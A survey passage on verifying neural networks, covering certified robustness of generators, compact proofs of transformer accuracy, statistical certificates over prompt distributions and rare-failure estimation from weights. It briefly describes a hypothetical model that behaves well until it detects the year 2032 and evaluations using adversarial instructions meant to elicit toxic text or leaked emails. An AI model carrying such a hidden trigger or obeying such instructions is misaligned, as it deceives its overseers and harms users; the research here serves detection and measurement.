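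Interval arithmetic gives the range $[0, 1]$ for each pixel, so it allows both to be white. Linear bounds don't help either, because they enclose the generator's images in a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The generator produces $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the set also contains their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, which violates the property. For photographs, the average of a face looking left and the same face looking right is a blur that no good generator would produce, but a verifier that encloses the images in one convex set has to include it.

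Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, avoid this by following the bent path itself. They use autoencoders, which consist of an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that turns such a list back into an image. Moving in a straight line between the encodings of two photographs makes the decoder produce a gradual change, such as a turning head. Their verifier, ApproxLine, bounds the share of this line on which a classifier's answer stays the same:

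1. Start with a single segment between the two encodings, with weight 1.
2. Cut each segment wherever a neuron in the next layer switches on or off, and divide its weight in proportion to the lengths of the pieces.
3. Carry the end points through the layer. The layer is linear on each piece, so the result is exact.
4. When there are too many segments, enclose runs of short neighbouring ones in a box, add up their weights, and carry the box onwards with interval arithmetic.
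5. After the last layer, add up the weights of everything that certainly has the right answer for the lower bound, and of everything that might have it for the upper bound.

In the toy generator, the path breaks at $x = 0$ into two segments with weight 0.5 each. On each segment, one pixel is black throughout, which proves the property. The first pixel exceeds 0.6 on 40% of one segment, so it exceeds 0.6 with probability exactly 0.2. If ApproxLine had replaced that segment with a box, it could only bound this probability between 0 and 0.5, because a box does not record how the weight is distributed inside it.

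Mirman and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, at 64 × 64 pixels. The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and a second network with 24,676 neurons detected 40 attributes, such as baldness or a beard. For 100 pairs of matching photographs, they bounded how often the detected attributes stay the same along the line between the two encodings. The bounds were less than 0.2 percentage points apart on average and took under 30 seconds to compute. Tracking every segment exactly often exhausted the graphics card's memory, and sampling often failed to reach the same precision within a minute. They could not prove anything with a method based on zonotopes, which are convex.

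They also verified two transformations. When a head turned from one side to the other, at least 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole line. When they added a moustache to a face, 30 attributes provably stayed the same, including "bald" and "young". The attribute "no beard" stayed the same for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

These narrow bounds are possible because a line has only one dimension. As with the boxes for ACAS Xu, splitting takes much more computation with each added dimension, and the encodings had 32 or 64 dimensions. A single line has zero probability under a distribution over the whole space of encodings. The 83.52% therefore applies only to one face and one transformation, and any claim about new faces requires a sample of lines.

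The published version of this work, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* by Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021), calls the verifier GenProve. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also represents changes to an image as directions in a generator's input space. It identifies two properties that this space needs for precise certification, independence and continuity.

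### Learned fog and shear

A generator can also start from a real image and produce altered versions of it. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a conditional variational autoencoder on pairs of images with and without a certain change, such as fog. For a given image $x$, it produces

$$G\big(x,\; \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)\big),$$

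where the networks $\mu$ and $\sigma$ give the mean and standard deviation of the generator's internal code, and $z$ selects one version of the change. The property is that the classifier gives the correct label for every $z$ with $\|z\| \le \delta$.

These generators end in sigmoid functions, one for each of the 784 or 3,072 pixels. A sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped curve that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, and splitting neurons into on and off cases cannot make it linear. Wu and colleagues first enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and run the verifier Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample, they check whether its values lie on the true curves, which would make it real. If the values don't, they add a bound made of two straight pieces that meet on the curve and exclude the false value, then run Marabou again. Refining every sigmoid at once would create too many cases, so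 they add at most 30 bounds in the first round and double the limit in each later round.

For sheared digits, linear bounds alone certified an average $\delta$ of 0.104 on the smallest pair of networks. Marabou's case splitting raised this to 0.139, and the refinement raised it to 0.157.

Wu and colleagues then tested ten kinds of change on the first 100 test images that a classifier labelled correctly, with 20 minutes per image. The table gives the number of certified images.

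| Change | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

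Even the last column covers only mild changes. In the model, $z$ has a standard normal distribution, so if $z$ is a single number, 38% of its probability lies within 0.5 of zero and only 8% within 0.1. If $z$ has more dimensions, the shares are smaller. The changes came from image-processing code rather than photographs taken in fog, so the experiments don't test how well a generator learns real weather.

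Classifiers with similar accuracy can differ widely in how many images the verifier certifies. Wu and colleagues compared two training methods that did not account for shear. On sheared digits from the generator, the classifiers had accuracies of 78.7% and 79.5%, but at $\delta = 0.1$ the verifier certified 37.0% of the images for the first and 73.8% for the second. Some of this gap may come from timeouts, which can leave safe images uncertified. A classifier trained on the generator's own output reached 96.5% accuracy, with 86.6% of images certified.

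Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generator limits the guarantee. They recommend that people inspect the counterexamples to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, but a successful proof produces no counterexamples to inspect.

### Generators that run backwards

GANs and autoencoders make it easy to draw images but hard to calculate how probable a given image is. Flow models can do both, because each of their layers has an exact inverse. One such layer splits its input into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

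$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 + m(x_1).$$

The function $m$ can be any network, since subtracting $m(y_1)$ inverts the layer. The layer distorts the space but preserves volumes, so the images with the highest probability density come from the noise with the highest density.

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses the generative network to choose which inputs a proof covers. If the network's input noise follows a Laplace distribution, the noise vectors of highest density form a shape with flat faces, which linear constraints can describe exactly. The shape's size determines how much of the probability it contains, such as 1%. A verifier that searches this shape considers only the generative network's most typical images.

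In one experiment, flow models were trained on MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, and a verifier searched for images that a classifier assigns to a given digit with low confidence. The verifier returned static without the flow model, but returned images that looked like sevens and eights when the search was limited to the most typical 1% under the model.

The positive proofs covered much less. Abu Zaid and colleagues proved that classifiers with up to 15 layers label every image in part of the top 1% as a zero. They could not cover the full 1% because the verifier ERAN could not represent the whole set. The exact verifier Marabou timed out after 200 seconds on a region that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds. Even a proof for the full 1% would leave out 99% of the digits the model generates. For 100 independent Laplace variables, covering 99% instead of 1% multiplies the radius by about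 1.6 but the volume by about $10^{20}$.

### Generators with few inputs and diffusion models

The verification competition includes generators that are feasible to verify because they have few inputs. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of problems in which a GAN generates the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. A second network estimates the distance to that vehicle, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. The joined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, the distance and four noise values, and each problem restricts these to small ranges.

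Another set joins a generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two noise values. Wang and Tsiotras made some of the set's questions probabilistic, and box splitting settled all of those. A generator can therefore make an image network about as easy to verify as ACAS Xu, with sound bounds on a violation probability. But the two noise values have to represent all the variation in shadows, stains and weather on a taxiway.

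*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the same idea to driving by searching polytopes in a low-dimensional space instead of sets of images. The paper treats the two searches as equivalent, but they are equivalent only if the decoder can produce every image in the set.

Most modern image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many steps. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025) verified small diffusion models that plan vehicle paths rather than draw images. They searched for boxes of noise inputs for which every generated path provably meets a requirement, such as avoiding all obstacles, and then drew noise only from those boxes, so the planner always meets the requirement.

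In Giacomarra and colleagues' experiments, each verification run took about two minutes for a GAN and two hours for a diffusion model, although the diffusion models used only six steps. Every step runs the network again, so the verifier has to bound six passes in sequence. The noise also has as many dimensions as the output, so a diffusion model that works directly on pixels would need 784 noise inputs even for an MNIST digit. Plain interval arithmetic gave useless bounds, so they used CROWN, but they still could not handle diffusion models for a drone in three dimensions.

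Their boxes are useful for steering a generator but not for measuring how often it fails, because with 24 noise values, a box that extends 0.1 in each direction has a probability of less than $10^{-26}$.

### Which real images the proof covers

A generator with fewer noise inputs than pixels can produce only a set of images with zero volume in the space of all images. A scanned digit will almost never lie exactly in this set, and a proof about the generated images does not apply to a digit even slightly outside it. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) notes that the closest misclassified image of any kind is never further away than the closest one the generator can produce, and it can be much closer.

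To cover real images, a proof has to include a margin around the generator's outputs. Suppose a verifier proves the property for every image within $\beta$ per pixel of $G(z)$, for all $z$ in some region $B$. Then a real image can violate the property only if it lies outside this margin. We can bound the share of such images by taking new real images and searching for a $z$ in $B$ that reproduces each one to within $\beta$. If the search fails, we count the image as uncovered, so the bound remains valid even when the search misses a suitable $z$. The generator only has to come close to almost all real images, not produce them with the right frequencies.

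The generator can move a stroke to match a new digit, so the digit is much more likely to be within $\beta$ of some generated image than of one of 10,000 fixed test images. It may still not be within $\beta$ of any generated image, because a single pixel at the edge of a stroke can differ by more than $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ covers more digits but makes the property harder to prove, and more noise inputs let the generator produce a wider range of images but slow down verification.

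A violation probability is accurate only if the generator also produces inputs with the right frequencies, which a proof over a whole region does not require. Generators can get these frequencies badly wrong. In two of Giacomarra and colleagues' planning tasks, none of the training paths hit an obstacle, but only 8% and 11% of the GANs' paths met the requirements. A verifier using these generators as the input distribution would mostly have examined paths unlike any in the data. The transfer rules for population models also apply here, but the distance between a GAN's distribution and that of real images is hard to measure.

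Rare images are the hardest for the generator to cover. A handwriting style that makes up one in 100,000 digits has a 55% chance of not appearing among MNIST's 60,000 training images. If it doesn't appear, the generator has no example of it to learn from, and a proof that violations occur less than once in a million generated digits might not cover any digit in that style.

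## Transformers: proofs of average accuracy and certificates over prompts

Language models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. There are finitely many inputs of a given length, but usually too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens, and each further token multiplies that number by 50,000.

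The input distribution is also harder to define than for digits or aircraft encounters. Prompts, the texts that people give a language model, include questions, computer code, whole books and deliberate attacks. The mixture changes whenever people find a new use for the model.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

In a transformer, each position in the sequence collects information from other positions through attention:

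$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The network computes the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the tokens. Multiplying $Q$ by $K^{\mathsf T}$ gives a score for every pair of positions. Softmax turns each position's scores into weights, and each position's output is the average of the rows of $V$ under those weights.

The networks in the earlier sections mostly multiplied uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, and interval arithmetic does not account for how they are related. If $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, interval arithmetic bounds $x \cdot x$ by $[-1, 1]$, although a square is never negative. Softmax adds a similar error. Suppose two positions have scores between 0 and 1, so each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and both positions carry the value 1. The weighted average is exactly 1, but interval arithmetic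 gives a range from 0.54 to 1.46 because it does not account for the weights adding up to 1. Softmax and products of two variables are also difficult for mixed-integer programming because, unlike a ReLU, they do not split into a finite number of linear cases.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) removed part of this looseness. Suppose a verifier knows only a range for each score. Raising the score at position $i$ increases the weighted average if the value there, $c_i$, is above the current average and decreases it if $c_i$ is below. At the maximum, the positions with the largest values therefore have their highest possible scores and all the others have their lowest. The verifier can sort the values and try each place to split the list, so the number of candidates grows linearly with the length of the sequence. In the example above, this gives exactly 1. Rezazadeh and Davoodi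 prove that no sound method can do better from the score ranges alone. Their method certified more inputs of small attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 when built into a verifier like CROWN.

These proofs still apply only near one input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, also from 2026, likewise defines the problem for a given input and radius $\varepsilon$. For text, the radius applies to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, so a certificate covers replacing a word with a synonym if the synonym's numbers are close enough. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove other local properties, such as which positions still receive the most attention when the input changes slightly. The networks are also still small. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition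 had at most 76,000 parameters, while language models have billions.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

A proof can cover every input if the task is very simple. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers differed only in their random seed. Each had one layer, one set of attention weights (a "head"), no ReLUs and about 8,300 parameters.

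There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible input sequences, and training used less than 2.5% of them. If all are equally likely, accuracy is the share that the transformer gets right, so a lower bound on accuracy gives an upper bound on the violation probability. This bound covers all inputs, including those that nobody has tested.

A proof consists of a program and a theorem. The program takes any transformer of this design and returns a number, and the theorem, proved on paper, states that this number never exceeds the transformer's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular transformer therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because the theorem is short by comparison.

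The simplest program runs the transformer on every sequence and computes the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, in about $2^{47}$ operations. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues studied how the transformers work, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They found that the last position gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so nearly all of its attention goes to the largest number in the sequence. The transformer then copies whatever it attends to. Copying becomes unreliable for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

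A shorter proof exploits the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Fix the largest number and the last number, and compare the right answer with one wrong answer. Leaving aside the order of the sequence, let $a(t) > 0$ be the attention score of the number $t$ after exponentiation, $b(t)$ the amount by which copying $t$ favours the right answer, and $d$ the effect of the last number through a connection that bypasses attention. The right answer wins if

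$$\frac{\sum_i a(t_i)\,b(t_i)}{\sum_i a(t_i)} + d > 0, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sum_i a(t_i)\,\big(b(t_i) + d\big) > 0.$$

In the second form, each number contributes a separate term. If the two remaining numbers are 5 and 9, the sum is the average of the sum for two fives and the sum for two nines. If the right answer scores highest in both cases, it also scores highest in the mixed case. The program therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers, and the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It also assumes the worst possible order for each sequence. The check takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

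### What shorter proofs give up

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs. The table gives the average bounds for some of them, including those for transformers that find the largest of 20 numbers.

| Program | Operations, 4 numbers | Proved accuracy, 4 numbers | Proved accuracy, 20 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | Not feasible |
| At most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | 88.4% |
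| Small numbers grouped together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, without regrouping sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | 48.6% |
| Simplified attention scores as well | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | 54.7% |
| Cheapest error bounds for the simplified parts | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% | 32.1% |

The program in the third row avoids checking every combination of three numbers by treating all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assuming the worst case for them. It does this because large numbers receive far more attention.

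Regrouping the terms of a sum is a small change to a proof, but it can make the bound much tighter. Suppose $y$ lies between 0 and 10 and $z$ between 0 and 0.1, and we want the minimum of $-y$ plus $(y + z)$. The true minimum is 0, but minimising the two parts separately gives $-10$, because the first part uses $y = 10$ and the second uses $y = 0$. Interval arithmetic makes the same error on the toy network. If we first move the average of the second part over $z$, which is $y + 0.05$, into the first part, the parts become $0.05$ and $z - 0.05$, and their separate minima add up to 0.

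The methods in the last two rows save few operations on transformers this small. Their advantage is that the number of operations in the simplified parts grows more slowly with model size. But the program still has to multiply out the matrices that do the copying, and Gross and colleagues could not shorten that step much.

The results for 20 numbers are more impressive, because checking all $64^{20}$ (about $10^{36}$) possible sequences would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the proof in the second row takes less than two minutes. Random sampling is still far more precise, as it was for the aircraft networks. The average accuracy of these transformers is about 99.5%, and a million random sequences would measure it to within about 0.02 percentage points. The proof shows only that the violation probability is at most 11.6%, which is more than 20 times the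 true value.

In return, the proof does not depend on a sample and can be reused for other distributions. The program bounds the accuracy separately for each group of sequences and weights the groups by their probability only in the last step, so anyone with a different distribution can change the weights, as with the stored boxes for ACAS Xu. The new bound may be poor if most of the probability falls on sequences with small numbers, where the transformers do worst. Gross and colleagues leave the gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic to future work.

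### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. A trained network contains many small numbers with no apparent function. Their effects mostly cancel out, but unless a proof shows this, its bound must allow for the worst case, in which they all reduce accuracy.

Suppose a sum contains 10,000 independent errors, each $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ with equal probability. The magnitude of their total is typically around 1, but in the worst case it is 100. If the next layer amplifies these errors and adds its own, the gap between the typical and the worst case grows again.

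This already happened in the one-layer transformers. Their attention scores come from a product of four matrices. A very simple matrix approximates this product well, because the product's main component is about 620 times as large as the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

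In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview by Filan (2025), Gross compares this with random directions in a high-dimensional space. Such directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but proving it for a given collection generally means checking every pair. Gross adds that essentially all of the work in the proofs goes into bounding errors, and very little into describing how the network solves its task.

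### From toy tasks to a small language model

Later work extended the method to other components and tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Earlier researchers had explained most of such a network but had treated its ReLU layer as a black box or listed its output for every input. The paper explains that the layer approximates an integral by a sum, with each neuron contributing one term. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn group operations, which include modular addition, and found that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

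People had to write all of these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate them. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activations in all layers of a language model as a combination of a few "features". If the description of layer $l-1$ is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, then the description of layer $l$ is off by at most

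$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can amplify a difference and $e_l$ is the new error in that layer. Part of $e_l$ comes from features that interact, because a nonlinear layer does not simply add up their effects.

The formula also shows why the bounds fail. If $K_l$ is 10 in each of four layers, an initial error of 0.01 grows to 100 even if no layer adds new error. The experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were informative for a single ReLU layer but not for the whole model. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training reduced the interactions considerably. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, up from 10%. The penalty simplified the explanation but did not produce a useful bound for the whole model.

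Even a tight bound of this kind would cover less than the proofs for the largest-number task, because it applies only to the loss on a given dataset, such as the training data. Extending it to new text would again require statistics.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Chaudhary, Singh and colleagues developed statistical certificates for large language models, covering knowledge comprehension and counterfactual bias (whether a model's answers change in a biased way when the prompt mentions a different group of people). The certificates are based on sampled prompts and responses and do not use interval analysis or integer programming. Any guarantee about prompts outside the sample holds only with a stated confidence.

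The first step is to write a program that generates prompts. *Lumos* (2025), a system for specifying such programs, has an example based on a medical knowledge graph, a network of drugs and diseases linked by their relationships:

1. Pick a drug at random.
2. Pick a disease that the drug treats and another for which doctors should not prescribe it.
3. Ask which drug treats the first disease and is contraindicated for the second.
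4. Add background text about the drug and the two diseases.
5. Offer the right drug and three wrong ones as options, in random order.

This program defines an exact input distribution, so the share of correct answers is well defined. But if the program picks every drug with equal probability, a rarely taken drug counts as much as aspirin. Every question also has the same wording. The certificate applies to this distribution, not to the questions real patients ask.

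The next step is to draw $n$ prompts, count the $r$ prompts on which the model has the property of interest, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share in the whole distribution. Its lower end is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\Pr\left[\,\mathrm{Binomial}(n, p) \ge r\,\right] = \frac{\alpha}{2},$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence, and its upper end follows in the same way from the chance of seeing at most $r$. Unlike the standard-error formula used for MNIST, this interval is valid for any sample size and for shares close to 0 or 1.

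### Sound bounds on what a model might answer

A language model adds another source of randomness because it usually samples each token from a distribution it computes. One response is therefore not enough to establish how the model behaves on a prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) computes sound bounds on the probability that the response to a given prompt meets a requirement that can be checked automatically.

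Their algorithm resembles the box splitting for ACAS Xu, with partial responses in place of boxes. At each step, it takes the most probable unfinished response and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. Suppose the first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.6 and "Sure" with probability 0.3. If the response ends after "Sorry" 90% of the time, this acceptable response has probability 0.54, so the lower bound on the probability of an acceptable response is 0.54. If a leaked email address follows "Sure" half of the time and ends the response, this violation has probability 0.15, so the upper bound falls to 0.85.

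Wadhwa and colleagues ran this method on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, roughly 50,000 to 900,000 times as many as in the competition's largest vision transformer. They can do this because the prompt is fixed, so they run the network normally and treat its output probabilities as exact instead of bounding the network over a region of inputs. The method does not show what the model would do if even one word of the prompt changed.

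To cover a distribution of prompts, they combined these bounds with Clopper–Pearson intervals. Each prompt consisted of a request and an adversarial instruction meant to provoke a harmful response. They called a prompt risky if the algorithm proved that the model breaks the requirement with a probability above 10%. In the test for toxic language, 281 of 300 prompts were risky for Gemma-3-12B, so with 95% confidence at least 90% of the distribution is risky. For Qwen3-4B, 54 prompts were risky, which gives a lower limit of 14%. In a test with email addresses from the company Enron, at least 42% of the distribution was risky for each of the five models.

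Most of these certificates show that a model is unsafe. Showing that a model is safe requires prompts on which the algorithm proves that the violation probability is at most 10%. Qwen3-4B had 142 such prompts in the toxicity test, so by the same calculation they make up at least 41% of the distribution.

Wadhwa and colleagues report that their algorithm proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on sampled responses. But that method was also sound, and it counted only the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it drew. An ordinary statistical test would have been much stronger. If seven out of ten sampled responses are toxic, we can be more than 99.99% confident that the violation probability is above 10%. Ten responses take at most 320 runs of the model, while the algorithm needed 595 on average for Gemma's toxicity prompts.

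The distribution is also small, with no more than about 10,000 prompts per task (at most 50 requests, each paired with 100 to 200 instructions). At the reported speed of 300 prompts in 25 minutes, the algorithm could check them all in about 14 hours, which would make a confidence interval unnecessary. The remaining uncertainty is about requests outside the 50, and 300 prompts that share 50 requests are much weaker evidence about them than 300 independent prompts would be.

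Longer responses are also an obstacle, and the experiments limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens. If a model gives each token of its most likely response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 3% at 32 tokens but about $10^{-23}$ at 500. For the longer response length, the algorithm would have to examine an enormous number of responses to account for most of the probability.

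Certificates of this kind stop applying when people start to use a model differently. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that grade other models' answers. The distribution can include attacks, but any change to the prompt distribution, the model being graded or its sampling settings requires recalculating the certificate on new labelled data.

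### Estimating rare failures from the weights

Sampling has little chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion prompts, and bounds over all inputs are too loose for large models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work on the largest-number task, wants instead to estimate probabilities from a network's weights without requiring a proof that the estimate is right. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a trigger might be too rare to show up in tests, but distribution shift could make it common. Hilton's team tested several estimation methods on transformers with one to four layers.

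The latest results are for simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of fully connected networks with random weights when the inputs have a standard normal distribution. Their method describes the distribution by its cumulants and passes these through the network layer by layer. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution is from a normal distribution.

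A method that stops at second order can underestimate the probability of a large output, even on the toy network $y = |x|$. If $x$ has a standard normal distribution, $y$ has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, both of which can be calculated exactly from the two neurons. Treating $y$ as normal with these values gives a 2.3% probability that $y > 2$, when the true probability is 4.6%. It also gives a 9% probability that $y$ is negative, which is impossible. Higher cumulants would improve the estimate but would not guarantee that it is never too low, whereas a sound interval always contains the true value.

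In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the estimates needed around 1,000 times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. With four hidden layers, they needed 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling, though in theory they would beat it again in wider networks. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the present code loses some of the advantage in running time.

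The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. The method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, which would usually contain no such event.

The theorem behind the method bounds the average squared error over all random choices of weights, not the error for any particular network, and training selects weights that are far from random. Someone could also deliberately choose weights that make the estimate miss a failure. According to *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), matching the efficiency of random sampling on a model with just 432 parameters would be a major research breakthrough. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites others to improve the methods for random networks first, because the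 existing ones break down as depth grows.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is optimistic because of a conjecture from its *Competing with sampling*, which it calls the matching sampling principle. In Wu and colleagues' version, an estimate based on the weights can match any other estimation procedure, including sampling, if it can also use information about how the network was trained. If the conjecture is true, trained networks should also have good estimates, but these still would not be bounds.

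### Proofs written by AI

AI systems that write formal proofs could take over much of the human work. Several 2026 projects are steps toward this. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines neural networks inside Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so the theorem is about the same network that people run. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) combines AI with Lean to produce checked certificates for systems built around language models. No one seems to have published an AI-written proof yet that bounds a transformer's behaviour over a distribution of inputs.

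Checking a proof by computer removes errors in the reasoning but does not tighten the bound. For the largest-number task, an AI system could translate the theorem on paper into Lean, and the short proofs would still establish bounds of 95% or 70%. To prove a tighter bound, it would have to discover why the network's small errors cancel. Gross suggests using proofs as a target for this purpose, since an AI system cannot fake a short proof of a tight bound, while it could easily produce a plausible but wrong explanation in words.

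### Whether such guarantees can scale

Gross told Filan that he had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, provided that people are willing to change the model. Developers could train it further to suppress the noise, or rearrange it so that parts which avoid interfering with each other by chance would do so systematically. Models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token might also be easier to handle. Gross thinks that proving even a narrow property can be valuable. For example, proving that a web browser never prints a page unless the user clicks "print" also rules out attackers running arbitrary code on it, because such code could print.

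For models as companies deploy them today, Gross does not expect proofs that are much shorter than running the model on every input. In 2025 he was unsure whether a proof based on a crosscoder would take any less computation than that. Gross and colleagues had earlier called it an open question whether their approach scales, and said the answer depends largely on whether interpretability scales. Results since then support the more cautious view, because the bounds were useful for a model with 8,300 parameters but empty for one with 33 million.

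Filan also questioned what the theorem should state. A proof that a model predicts its training data well gives little information about rare catastrophic actions or about answers that look good but are not. Gross proposed using a much broader distribution, such as all token sequences up to some length, and having a second model judge whether each output is dangerous. He argued that the second model need not be very reliable, because a short enough proof would reveal how the first model produces its outputs. His proposal depends on finding a short proof over a far larger set of inputs, which is the step that has failed so far.

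Gross would rather have AI write ordinary software for critical systems and prove it correct. Filan pointed out that we still use human pilots and air traffic controllers, apparently because they do better than any program that people know how to verify.
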